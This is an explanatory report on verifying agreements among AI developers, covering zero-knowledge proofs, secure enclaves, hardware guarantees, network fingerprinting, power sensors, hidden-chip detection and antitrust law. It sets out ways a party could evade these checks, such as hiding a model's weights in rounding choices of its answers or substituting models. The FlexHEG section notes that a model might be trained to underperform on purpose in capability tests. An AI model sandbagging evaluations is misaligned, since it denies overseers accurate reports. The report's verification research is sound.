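A zero-knowledge proof lets the developer run the whole calculation itself and keep the weights secret. The auditor checks the proof instead of repeating the calculation.

1. **Commit to the model.** The developer publishes a short code that fixes every weight.
2. **Turn the calculation into equations.** A tiny model with weights 3 and 5 and inputs 2 and 4 gives three equations: 3 × 2 = 6, 5 × 4 = 20 and 6 + 20 = 26. A real model gives billions. Some of its functions are awkward to express as additions and multiplications, so the developer uses a table of correct inputs and outputs for them and proves that every pair it used is in the table.
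3. **Prove that the equations hold.** The developer answers random challenges about the hidden numbers. If an equation is false, it will almost certainly fail.
4. **Check the proof.** The auditor compares the proof with the commitment, the question and the model's answer.

Step 3 saves work because checking a long calculation with a random test is much faster than repeating it. Most of a language model's work is multiplying tables of numbers. Suppose a developer claims that multiplying a table with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) by one with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8) gives a table with rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). The auditor picks two random numbers, say 3 and 10. In each row of the claimed answer, the auditor multiplies the first number by 3 and the second by 10, then adds the results. This gives 277 and 629. The auditor does the same with the second table, which gives 75 and 101, and then uses these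 two numbers in place of 3 and 10 on the first table. This gives 1 × 75 + 2 × 101 = 277 and 3 × 75 + 4 × 101 = 629, which match the results from the claimed answer. If the developer had written 51 instead of 50, the claimed answer would have given 639 instead of 629.

For tables with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, multiplying them in full takes 64 billion small multiplications, while this test takes 48 million. Real systems use a related method called sumcheck, which works even though the auditor can't see the tables. Xia and colleagues explain that sumcheck reduces a claim about a sum of 2ⁿ terms to n short rounds of challenge and reply, so a sum of about a billion terms takes 30 rounds.

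Proofs can also keep entries in a secret sum within reasonable limits. C could write its incident count as six binary digits and prove, for each hidden digit b, that b × (b − 1) = 0. This is true only if b is 0 or 1, so the count must be between 0 and 63. Developers who train a shared classifier could use the same technique to show that their hidden updates stay within an agreed limit. It would catch absurd entries but not plausible false ones, such as a reported count of two when the true count is eight.

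### What proofs cost

Xia and colleagues collected the resource requirements that developers of proof systems had reported by November 2026. The figures below come from different hardware and security settings, so they are only roughly comparable.

| System | What it proves | Weights in the model | Time to make the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | One pass through 2,048 tokens of text | 13 billion | 803 seconds |
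| DeepProve | A whole generated text | 0.27 billion | About 0.7 seconds per token at best |
| VeriLoRA | One step of fine-tuning | 13 billion | About 250 seconds |
| zkLLMPoT | A result on 512 tokens of test text | 13 billion | 131 seconds for the parts of the calculation it covers |
| Attestable | Generated text | 31 billion | 0.019 seconds per token |

The Attestable figure is about 20 times faster per token than zkLLM's, with a model more than twice as large. If it is accurate, the other figures look out of date. But it comes from a blog post by the company that sells the system, and nobody has peer-reviewed it.

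Xia and colleagues also ran several systems themselves. Using zkLLM on a model with seven billion weights, they needed 47.8 seconds to prove one layer's work on 2,048 tokens, 249 times as long as the calculation itself. For 1,024 tokens, the proof took 341 times as long as the calculation. The model has 32 layers, so a full proof for 2,048 tokens would take about 25 minutes. For fine-tuning a model of the same size, proofs took between 5,000 and 11,100 times as long as the fine-tuning step itself, although VeriLoRA's developers had reported a factor of about 1,000.

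Proofs about AI calculations take a lot of computing power, partly because AI chips are built to multiply numbers of 8 or 16 bits, while many proofs use numbers of about 256 bits. A proof also has to account for every intermediate value in the calculation. In VeriLoRA, a single fine-tuning step on a model with seven billion weights needs about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total. The work fits on one 80-gigabyte chip only because the system handles one layer at a time.

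Xia and colleagues found no single bottleneck that a faster chip could remove. In VeriLoRA, proving that the weights matched their commitment took 11.5 seconds regardless of text length, which was a large share of the total time for short texts and a small share for long ones. In zkLLM, recalculating the model's intermediate values in a form that suits the proof took 44% of the time with 2,048 tokens. The researchers also tried four software changes to zkLLM, one after another. Some sped it up and others slowed it down, and the total time went from 29.1 seconds to 29.0.

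Checking a proof usually takes between milliseconds and a few seconds, but VeriLoRA's longest checks took more than 39 seconds. Even those are convenient for an auditor who might otherwise need the weights and a data centre.

People disagree about how soon proofs will be ready for the largest models. In April 2026, Bicakci judged in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* that proofs still required too much computation to be practical for models with tens of billions of weights. A month later, *AViD Workshop 2026* reported that researchers had been closing the gap for two years, and that proofs could increasingly plausibly keep pace with frontier models in the coming years. Measurements by Xia and colleagues support Bicakci's view if every answer must be proved, but are less discouraging if proving a sample is enough.

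### Checking that customers get the tested model

An evaluator that has tested a model can record the commitment to its weights. The developer must later show that the answers customers receive come from the same weights. The auditor should choose which answers to check from those customers received, because otherwise the developer could run the tested model only when an auditor was watching. Customers could help by checking that their own conversations appear in the developer's committed log.

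If the developer used a different model for 1% of answers, requiring proofs for 300 answers chosen at random would expose it 95% of the time. At zkLLM's speed of 803 seconds per proof for a model with 13 billion weights, 300 proofs would take a single chip about 67 hours. If the time grew in proportion to the model's size, 300 proofs for a model with two trillion weights would take about 10,000 chip-hours, which a frontier developer could easily afford. The main obstacle is that none of the systems Xia and colleagues list has handled a model anywhere near that size.

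A valid proof may also show less than it seems to. Xia and colleagues cite an attack in which the developer keeps a large model's design and number of weights but chooses weights that make it behave like a much smaller model. The proof is still valid because the developer really did run the committed weights. Testing the committed model first would expose this, as long as the evaluator recorded the same commitment. Xia and colleagues also found that the reworked public version of zkLLM they ran did not tie the values of the weights to the proven claim, so someone could change the weights and the proof would still pass. An auditor therefore needs an expert to read the proof software as well as the proof.

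Most proof systems first convert the model into a simpler number format. As Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues point out, the proof then covers a slightly different calculation from the one the GPU performed, so the proven answer may not match the customer's word for word. The commitment also covers only what the developer puts in it. If it leaves out the hidden instructions and safety filters around the model, the developer can change how the product behaves without changing the weights.

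Anthropic has tried to trace answers to weights inside its own systems. FAR.AI's report quotes the company's public commitment to develop a "prototype of provable inference", a method of signing a model's outputs so they can be attributed to a specific set of weights. This was one of two "moonshot" security projects the company had chosen by April 2026. In May, Anthropic moved the deadline for the first phase of its moonshot work from 15 May to 30 September to put the resources into more basic security improvements.

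On 19 October, Anthropic announced that it had achieved the goal. It had built a prototype that works on the systems serving its models and checks that outputs come from particular weights. It had also begun signing all its internal token traffic, which had already exposed one very rare, harmless fault. The company now calls the project "inference verification" because it thinks "provable inference" suggests too narrow an approach when several could provide the same assurance.

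This is an advance on a research paper because the prototype runs on production systems. But the account is Anthropic's own, and it doesn't explain the method, the cost or how often the check would miss a substituted model. Also, the project's purpose was to protect Anthropic from tampering. A signature made with Anthropic's key can show its engineers that nobody altered an answer in transit. It shows a rival only that Anthropic signed the answer, so the rival would still need a proof, a chip's attestation or someone independent to repeat the work.

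### Linking a score to a model

A developer that reports a safety score of 97% has to show which model it tested, which questions it used and how it marked the answers. Bicakci proposes a kind of record that could help here, though it was designed for public agencies that use AI to assess grant applications. A secure enclave signs a record that links the original application, the cleaned-up version the model read, the model, the marking instructions and the result. Someone who appeals can then confirm that the agency used the model and instructions it claimed. Bicakci notes that this doesn't show the result was fair or correct.

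A similar record for a safety test would need to list every question, including those the model failed. Bicakci warns that an operator could feed the model a filtered version of an application, and a developer could likewise drop the hardest questions. If a model gives harmful answers to 30 of 1,000 questions and the developer drops 20 of them, the model's score rises from 97% to about 99%. To prevent this, the evaluator should commit to the full set of questions before the test, and the enclave should refuse to sign a score for an incomplete set.

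Researchers have also built zero-knowledge proofs of test results. *Private, Verifiable, and Auditable AI Systems* (South, 2025) presents proofs of a model's performance and fairness that keep its weights secret. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put the largest model proven with this approach at about 250,000 weights, which is tiny by current standards. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) proves that committed weights reach a claimed value on a given set of test texts, for models of up to 13 billion weights.

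But the *zkLLMPoT* statement makes the model's design and the test texts public. The developer would see the questions anyway, because it has to run the model on them to make the proof. This kind of proof therefore suits public tests, and an enclave is a better fit when the questions must stay secret. The proven value is also a numerical measure computed from the text, whereas many safety scores depend on a person or another model judging whether an answer is harmful. That judgement would need its own check.

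### Proving that training stayed under a limit

Companies and governments often use computing power as a rough measure of how capable a model might be. The EU's AI Act, for example, places extra duties on models trained with more than about 10²⁵ calculations. Llama 3.1, Meta's model with 405 billion weights, used about 3.8 × 10²⁵. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that computing is easier to control than data or algorithms because it requires large numbers of physical chips, and they describe it as easy to measure and verify. But regulators still rely on developers' own figures for how much computing went into a particular model.

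If the developer commits to a model's design and the amount of data in each segment of training, an auditor can work out how much computing each segment required. The developer can keep a running total and prove after each segment that it is still below the limit, without revealing the total. The developer also has to prove which weights the run started from. Otherwise it could split one large run into two smaller ones, each below the limit, and begin the second with the weights from the first. Requiring runs to start from weights generated using a public random number would rule this out.

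Existing proofs of training were not designed for this purpose. *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) defines them as proofs that a developer trained a model correctly on a committed dataset, which reveal nothing else about the model or the data. But *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that such proofs reveal the training procedure, which is often a trade secret.

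Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a design that would keep the procedure secret as well. The developer would commit to its intermediate results as it trained, and an auditor would ask for proofs of randomly chosen parts. They estimate that this would add between 2% and 10% to the cost of a $100 million training run, not counting the cost of the proofs. They cite an earlier estimate that proving the entire training run would multiply the computing required by about 500,000.

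In June 2026, they thought a working demonstration was about 36 months away, and they list 13 unsolved problems. The design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, training across several data centres, or models that use only some of their weights for each token, all of which matter for current frontier models. Xia and colleagues cite the paper under a more cautious title, *Proposals and challenges for zero-knowledge verification of frontier AI training*.

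Even a perfect proof of one run can't show whether the developer left out another. The developer could also invent a consistent log of a small run that never happened, to account for the time its chips spent training something larger. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues acknowledge that commitments made only by the developer can't rule this out. They propose adding an independent device that records hashes of the data passing between machines. Proving that no other run took place requires monitoring whole data centres.

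### Choosing between proof, enclave and recomputation

| | Zero-knowledge proof | Secure enclave | Recomputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the other side has to trust | The mathematics and the proof software | The chip maker, and whoever can physically reach the machine | Whoever repeats the work, who also sees the weights and data |
| Cost | Hundreds of times the plain calculation for inference, and thousands for fine-tuning | A slowdown of a few percent | The sampled work over again, plus the cost of making results repeatable |
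| Readiness in late 2026 | Working systems for models of up to 13 billion weights, and one company's claim of 31 billion | In use for models that fit on one chip, but not yet practical for the largest | Prototypes for inference; untested for frontier training |
| Best suited to | Small models, or a few sampled answers | Secret tests of models already on sale | Checking samples from a committed log |

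The developers can start keeping evidence before they choose a method. Xia and colleagues recommend committing to intermediate results during the work and proving only a sample later, since a commitment takes far less computation than a proof. Two rivals could start committing to their training logs now, have a neutral auditor rerun a few segments of the training, and switch to proofs if the computation they require falls enough.

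The parties would need to agree on what to store and for how long, because a commitment is useless if the developer has deleted the data behind it. For a model the size of Llama 3.1, one copy of the weights takes up about 810 gigabytes, and copies from 100 consecutive steps take up 81 terabytes. The developer could instead save the weights occasionally and re-run the steps in between when an auditor asks for them. This saves storage, but the re-run must reproduce the original steps exactly. The contract should treat a missing segment as a failed check, or a developer could claim to have lost the one the auditor picked.

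## Agreeing on a joint slowdown and checking that it holds

Rivals that agree to slow down need to know that nobody is hiding training runs missing from the declared logs. Checking this is much harder than auditing a log, because the inspected party owns the chips and the building, and may be a state with its own spies and chip laboratories.

### Who is asking for a verified slowdown

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a short letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories said the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (Fortune, 2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but didn't say what the tools should be. They didn't call for a pause (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*). Axios'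 *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a growing belief among AI leaders that progress might soon have to slow, but that no company could risk slowing down alone.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive made a more specific request in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wants evaluators with employee-like access inside every frontier company, then common limits among companies in democratic countries, and finally coordination with authoritarian governments. He regards the evaluators as the key to verifying any promise to slow down, and compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. He acknowledges that compliance abroad will be difficult to verify. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called for legislation that would include limits on how fast AI systems improve themselves, but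 he still thought a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

His position makes verification harder because the data centres keep running, so an inspector has to tell permitted work from forbidden work. If every chip were switched off, the inspector could confirm it with an electricity meter.

The US and Chinese governments have asked for less than a verified slowdown. During a Chinese state visit in September 2026, the White House announced a continuing dialogue and a hotline for reporting AI incidents. A hotline lets one government warn the other about an accident, but it doesn't limit AI development or provide a way to check whether a limit is being followed.

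Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that the AI race is dangerous but doubts that the companies in it should police themselves, particularly when Amodei's company is winning and preparing to go public. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development. It had some grounds for this, since Amodei also supports restrictions on selling advanced chips to China and argues that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. China has little reason to accept inspections that would help preserve an American lead.

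Other doubts are about trust, and verification could address them. Vice President Vance said in 2025 that he didn't know whether the United States should pause, because China might carry on (quoted in Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*). Fist, Khan and colleagues are unsure whether the benefits of slowing down outweigh the drawbacks, but still recommend faster work on verification so that the option exists (*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*).

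### Secret conditional pledges

A developer that offers to pause first may look weak. Developers can avoid this by each submitting a secret pledge, such as "I pause if at least three others do". A protocol then looks for a group of developers whose conditions are all met if they pause together. If no such group exists, the pledges stay secret.

Suppose there are five developers. A needs one other to pause, B needs two, C and D need three each, and E refuses to pause at all. In a group of m developers, each has m − 1 others. Let N(t) be the number of developers that would accept t others or fewer. A group of m can pause together if

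N(m − 1) ≥ m

The protocol tries the largest group first. The last column shows what happens if D insists on four others instead of three.

| Size of group | Others each member would have | Willing developers | Willing developers if D needs four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Under the original pledges, A, B, C and D would each accept a group of four, so they pause. If D instead needs four others, no group meets the conditions of all its members. Without D, C has only two others and drops out, then B drops out, and A is left alone. This collapse also discourages D from staying out in the hope that the others will pause without it.

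The calculation needs only counting and comparing, so the developers could run it under secure multi-party computation (MPC) with no mediator. There is always a single largest group if having more participants never makes anyone less willing to pause. When two groups each meet all their members' conditions, the combined group does too, because every member has at least as many others pausing alongside them as before. The same reasoning applies to pledges that name companies, such as "I pause if A and one other do".

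Even a successful result reveals that E refused to pause. The other four are pausing, so any achievable condition E had set would have been met. The developers could hide the refusal by having the protocol announce only whether all five can pause, but they would lose the chance of a pause by four. They should also limit how often they run the protocol, as with yes-or-no questions.

A pledge alone doesn't bind anyone. E could submit "I pause if one other does", wait for its four rivals to stop, and secretly continue training. The protocol would have worked as designed and strengthened E's position. As in the payoff example, restraint lasts only if cheating is likely enough to be caught. If antitrust law allows it, competing companies could sign a contract beforehand that makes the result binding, and deposit money that a cheater would lose. States have no court that can reliably force them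 to comply, so each would depend on detecting a breach early enough to resume its own work. In either case, the parties should have the checks ready before they reveal the result.

### Comparing warheads without seeing them

Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem. A country that agrees to dismantle warheads might hand over fakes, but it won't let inspectors see a real warhead's design. A computer could examine each object and show only a green or red light, but each side would worry that the other had tampered with it.

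Glaser, Barak and Goldston, in *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (2014), proposed a method that needs no trusted computer. Inspectors fire neutrons through the object at detectors containing tiny droplets, which form bubbles when neutrons hit them. The bubbles stay in place, so people can count them afterwards without electronics.

Suppose the beam would produce 1,000 bubbles in a detector with nothing in the way, but only 300 behind a dense part of a genuine warhead. The owner knows this and secretly puts about 700 bubbles in that detector beforehand. Behind a thinner part, where 600 form, the owner puts in about 400. After the test, every detector contains about 1,000 bubbles, so the inspectors learn nothing about where the warhead is thick or thin. If a fake let through enough neutrons to make 450 bubbles instead of 300, the first detector would contain about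 1,150. Chance usually shifts a count of 1,000 by only about 32, so the inspectors would notice the extra 150.

The owner might try to adjust the hidden bubbles to suit a fake. To prevent this, the inspectors also test a reference warhead they have reason to believe is real, such as one they picked at random from a deployed missile. The owner prepares two sets of detectors, and the inspectors choose which set goes behind which object. If the owner has adjusted one set to suit the fake, that set has a 50% chance of ending up behind the real warhead, where it would give the wrong count. After five rounds with fresh detectors, the owner's chance of escaping detection is 1 in 32. An owner that cheats also risks revealing secrets, because the counts then depend on what is in the object.

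The 2014 work was a computer simulation. In 2016, Philippe, Goldston, Glaser and d'Errico demonstrated the method at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, using patterns of steel and aluminium cubes in place of warheads. The system distinguished the correct pattern from substantially different ones. The experiment showed that the physics works, but metal cubes are much simpler than a weapon, and no arms treaty relies on the method yet.

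### Sealed declarations for North Korea

Philippe, Glaser and Felten addressed an earlier stage of disarmament in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (2019). Inspectors usually want a full list of weapons and sites at the start, but a country such as North Korea might fear that its enemies would use the list to choose targets.

Under the proposal, the country would write the complete list immediately but hand over only commitments to it. As negotiations progressed, it would open entries in stages and let inspectors visit the sites they described, but it couldn't change the unopened entries in the meantime. If satellites spotted a suspicious building, inspectors could ask the country to open the matching entry, and a missing entry would show that the declaration was incomplete. The proposal was never put into practice, and talks with North Korea broke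 down in 2019.

AI developers could copy this method fairly directly. Each developer could commit to a list of its chips, with their serial numbers and locations, and reveal a few entries at a time. The developer would need to update the list often because chips are easier to move than missile bases.

The method of comparing warheads is less useful for AI because it requires a standard object to compare with, and there is no standard forbidden training run. The same chips can be used to train a dangerous model, answer customers' questions or forecast the weather, and Cankaya and colleagues note that computing power has far more peaceful uses than the material for nuclear bombs. Copies of a deleted model may also survive, whereas dismantling a warhead leaves one fewer.

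### Chips that report on themselves

Some proposals would put the checks next to the AI chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), a study commissioned by the British research agency ARIA, describes one such design, called FlexHEG. Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof case with a second processor, the guarantee processor. All data entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through the guarantee processor, which could record it, encrypt it and sign statements about it.

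The guarantee processors could also combine their records. For a model trained on 10,000 chips, they could add up the computation and sign a single statement that the total was below the agreed limit. Outsiders would not learn the exact total or anything about the model's design. If someone tried to open a chip's case, the case would erase the key used to sign these statements and could also blow microscopic fuses to destroy the AI chip.

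FlexHEG could enforce rules as well as report on them. A chip might halt a training run that exceeds the limit, or stop working unless its owner installed an approved update every three months. The chip's owner, or a group of states acting together, could have the power to change the rules.

The design has gaps even if the hardware works. It doesn't cover chips without a guarantee processor, which include all those already in use. Petrie and colleagues also want the processors to test a model's abilities, but they acknowledge that a developer might train a model to do badly on purpose, and that detecting this without exposing private details would be very difficult. Everyone would also have to trust the factories that made the processors and cases.

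Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, sorted 20 hardware-based mechanisms into those that are deployable now, need only engineering, need research, or are speculative. FlexHEG needs research. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would take between 18 months and four years to develop this kind of hardware, and that it would take another four years to become widespread. If they started in January 2027, it would become widespread between mid-2032 and early 2035. Nobody has worked out how much the guarantee processor would slow down the AI chip.

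A faster option is to use the counters that already record how many calculations an H100 chip has done. But these were built for finding faults, and the owner can access them through the chip's built-in software. Ansari considers this the weakest design against a dishonest owner, though it may be good enough if the owner is cooperative.

Ansari argues that the cases don't need to be impossible to open. A company will usually obey if cheating would leave it worse off than complying. A state may be able to open a chip in a specialised laboratory, but opening thousands would be impractical, and inspectors could look for damage afterwards. A bigger danger is that a state could plant a hidden flaw at the factory, affecting every chip from that production line.

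States may also refuse to import such chips because doing so would give someone else the power to switch off their data centres. Sharing that power among several governments might help, but Ansari rates joint approval of training runs as speculative, because nobody has built a prototype or decided what happens if one government doesn't reply.

### Recording a data centre's traffic

Cankaya and colleagues avoid the need for special AI chips by watching the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. Their device would work like this:

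1. It hashes all the data going in and out, and sends only the hashes to the other side's inspectors.
2. A piece of glass splits the light in the cable that carries the hashes, so the data centre's owner can see that nothing else is reaching the inspectors.
3. The device also releases data on a fixed schedule and replaces the parts of each message that a sender can normally choose freely. Otherwise, the owner could hide a signal in them, rather like tapping out Morse code.
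4. The replacements have to be random, so each side commits to a number before both reveal them, and the device combines the two. Neither side can then control the result.
5. Later, the inspectors pick some of the hashes. The owner sends the original data to a secure facility, which checks that they match the hashes and repeats the work that the owner says produced them.

Each side can check the other's equipment by watching the light that comes out of it, so neither has to trust a processor supplied by the other.

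The device could show that the data centre's declared work accounts for the traffic, without giving the inspectors any readable data. But a dishonest owner could still hide information in a model's answers. Inspectors who repeat the calculation have to tolerate small rounding differences, so the owner could spell out a secret message by choosing between words that rounding might have produced anyway. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this could carry about 0.1 bits per token. In a data centre with 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, that comes to

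0.1 × 200,000 × 2,000 = 40 million bits per second

At that speed, a one-terabyte model could leak out in less than three days. This is the worst case, in which every chip is busy and the owner controls every answer. Making the calculations exactly repeatable would prevent most of this leakage. Faked breakdowns could leak only about 1,000 bits a day.

The device also can't detect what happens inside the building. The owner could train a forbidden model and keep it there until the agreement ended, or run a secret experiment and send out one word saying it had worked. Inspectors would also have to make sure nobody used a radio or carried a disk out.

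Ansari's list of mechanisms doesn't include network taps. Cankaya and colleagues have not yet tested a physical device, but they think a small team could build a demonstration in a few months because banks and armed forces already use most of the parts. That looks plausible for a single server, but protecting a data centre with 100,000 chips against a hostile state would take much more work.

### Power sensors and full memories

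Electricity meters are already available, and they could show that a supposedly idle data centre was busy, because training a large model uses a lot of power steadily for weeks. They reveal very little about a company's secrets, and *AViD Workshop 2026* describes this lack of detail as an advantage when the checks are between countries. Sensors outside the chips may also be harder for a state to fool than chips that report on themselves. Researchers at the workshop discussed early work on using finer measurements to distinguish between types of AI computation.

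Power readings can't easily distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. Ansari rates them as deployable now for rough detection, but says they need more engineering and other signals to identify AI. Researchers working in cooperative data centres have recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model by combining power readings with network traffic and chip activity. But nobody has systematically tested such a system against an owner trying to disguise the work.

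At the workshop, Mauricio Baker of RAND outlined another proposal, which would use proofs that a chip's memory has been erased. An inspector would send, for example, 80 gigabytes of random data to a chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. Random data can't be compressed, so storing it would leave no room for anything else. The inspector would then ask for a hash of the data combined with a fresh random number. If the correct answer arrives quickly, the chip must be holding the data.

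Inspectors could repeat this memory-filling test during a pause to show that chips are idle, or fill 60 gigabytes and leave 20 for smaller permitted jobs. Filling the whole memory takes about a minute over a connection of ten gigabits per second. The proof reveals nothing about the model that was there before, and it doesn't require new chips. But it covers only the moment of the test, and the erased model may still be on a disk elsewhere. The inspector also has to make sure that no other computer is holding the data and supplying the answers. Ansari doesn't rate this method either, and the workshop report lists it among directions for future research.

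| Proposal | What it would show | What it would miss | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlexHEG | Whether work on these chips stayed within agreed rules | Chips without the device; flaws planted at the factory | Needs research |
| Network fingerprinting | Whether declared work accounts for a data centre's traffic | Secret work that stays inside; messages hidden in answers | Not rated; no hardware demonstration |
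| Power sensors | Whether a site is busy, and roughly with what | The purpose of the work | Ready for rough detection |
| Memory-erasure proofs | That a chip's memory held nothing else during a test | Copies elsewhere; work between tests | Not rated; research proposal |

Ansari considers physical inspection the only verification method that is fully deployable today. Inspectors could start with a simple pause, in which everyone can see that some buildings are switched off. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, likewise recommend switching off any chips that inspectors can't otherwise verify. Switching off chips is expensive for the owner, so better technology would mainly help by letting permitted work continue.

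### Chips that nobody has declared

All these methods apply only to buildings that inspectors already know about. Koopmanschap and Barten, who work at the Existential Risk Observatory, think finding hidden chips is the part of verification most likely to fail.

The research organisation Epoch AI counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten, who use these figures, think further work could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch's public catalogue of large data centres gives locations for only about 15% of the total, though Epoch didn't look for small data centres.

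Satellites are good at finding large data centres. One with 10,000 H100 chips uses about ten megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. A program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every site above ten megawatts in its sample and missed four smaller ones. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. These results come from a single study of sites that nobody had tried to hide. Intelligence agencies may do better, but deliberately hidden sites would be harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a hidden site can't be ruled out even at 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

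Whether such a site matters depends on the limit in the agreement. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ calculations per second. If 10,000 of them ran at 40% of that speed for 90 days, they would do

10,000 × 0.4 × 10¹⁵ × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 3 × 10²⁵ calculations

This is slightly less than Meta used to train Llama 3.1. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposed treaties with fixed limits of 10²⁴, 10²⁵, 10²⁷ and 10²⁷. The hidden site would exceed the two lower limits within three months but would need about eight years to reach 10²⁷. With 100,000 chips, it would take less than ten months. A higher limit is therefore much easier to enforce, but it permits more powerful models. The limit would probably have to fall over time, as developers learn to get the same abilities from less computing.

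A cheater could also split training across many small sites. Ansari cites companies that have trained models with up to ten billion weights across continents over ordinary internet connections. It is unclear whether this method can produce models that keep up with the best ones, but it would weaken any check that relies on finding one large building.

New chips are easier to track than old ones. One company, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced processors, and only three companies make the fast memory they need. Inspectors could record each chip as it leaves the factory and follow it to a declared site. They could check its location later by sending it a question and timing the signed reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within two milliseconds must have come from less than 300 kilometres away. Ansari thinks this needs only engineering, and cites an estimate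 of under $1 million to set up and run the system for several years. But new chips may not stay easy to track if China and others learn to make comparable ones.

Human sources can help find chips that no register covers. A large secret data centre needs builders, engineers and electricity suppliers, any of whom might reveal it. A site with 100 chips needs far fewer people, so it is less likely to be exposed this way.

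### When most alarms are false

When violations are rare, even an accurate check can produce mostly false alarms. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above ten megawatts. If there are 1,000 and two are secretly training a forbidden model, a sensor that catches 95% of forbidden runs and wrongly flags 5% of honest sites would raise about 50 false alarms and at most two correct ones. These rates are assumed, because Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring raises false alarms.

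On average, the sensor would flag about 1.9 of the two violating sites and 49.9 of the 998 compliant ones, so fewer than 4% of its alarms would be real. If inspectors extended the search to 20,000 smaller sites, they would get about 1,000 false alarms.

A second check helps a lot if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. For example, inspectors could apply another test with the same error rates and act only when both tests raise an alarm.

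| Number of checks that must agree | Guilty sites flagged | Honest sites flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.90 | 49.9 | 4% |
| 2 | 1.81 | 2.5 | 42% |
| 3 | 1.71 | 0.1 | 93% |

In practice, the mistakes may be related. A weather centre's supercomputer could cause false alarms on both a power sensor and a network sensor for the same reason. Inspectors would do better to combine different kinds of evidence, such as a power reading, a check of the chip register and a visit.

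A pact between five companies would cover fewer sites, but repeated checks would cause the same problem. If the companies together had 40 honest data centres, checking each one once with a 5% false-alarm rate would produce two false alarms on average. With monthly checks, each honest data centre would have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. If any alarm allowed the other companies to resume racing, the pause would almost certainly collapse even if nobody cheated.

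The parties should therefore agree in advance on what happens after an alarm. The inspectors could first ask the site's owner for an explanation and a random sample of its records. If these didn't settle the matter, they could visit the building, under rules that limit what they may look at. The other parties would keep to the pause meanwhile, so each step needs a deadline. At the speed assumed above, a site with 100,000 chips can do about 3 × 10²⁴ calculations a day, so it would pass the 10²⁵ limit in three days.

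## Antitrust law, liability, cost and the decision to join

Rivals could agree on how to handle every alarm and still never begin the pause, because their lawyers may tell them that the agreement violates antitrust law. Before using even a working protocol, they also have to consider how a court could use the answer against them, who will run the system and pay for it, and whether they would do better by staying out.

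### How American courts judge agreements between rivals

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Felstead explains that courts apply it in two main ways. They usually treat agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output as illegal per se, which means illegal regardless of any benefits. They judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforce the law, but private plaintiffs bring most of the cases and can claim three times their losses.

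Safety is a weak defence for an agreement that works by suppressing competition. In the 1970s a society of engineers forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978. An antitrust specialist quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks the decision may stop courts from accepting AI safety as a justification for reduced competition.

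Courts generally judge information exchanges under the rule of reason. The main danger is that companies will use what they learn to stop competing, so future prices and release dates are much riskier to share than old technical faults. Hiding the raw data helps, because a company can't adjust to a rival's plans without seeing them. But encryption can't make an unlawful agreement lawful. If three companies compute the average of their planned prices and agree to charge it, they have fixed a price, even though none of them saw the others' figures.

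### Incident counts, attacker lists and a pause

**Pooled incident counts** look fairly safe. Felstead thinks sharing incident reports is unlikely to raise serious antitrust concerns, and a total reveals less than the reports do. An old health care policy, which other industries also used as a guide, gives a rough idea of what cautious lawyers look for. It protected surveys of prices and costs if an outsider collected the data, the figures were more than three months old, and at least five companies contributed, with none supplying more than 25% of any total. The three developers in the secret sum would not have qualified, since B alone supplied nine of the 15 incidents, or 60%. The agencies withdrew the policy in 2023 because they considered it too permissive. Incidents aren't prices, so the developers could fall well outside these limits without breaking the law. The legal risk would be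 higher if they pooled incidents per million conversations, because the number of conversations is close to a sales figure.

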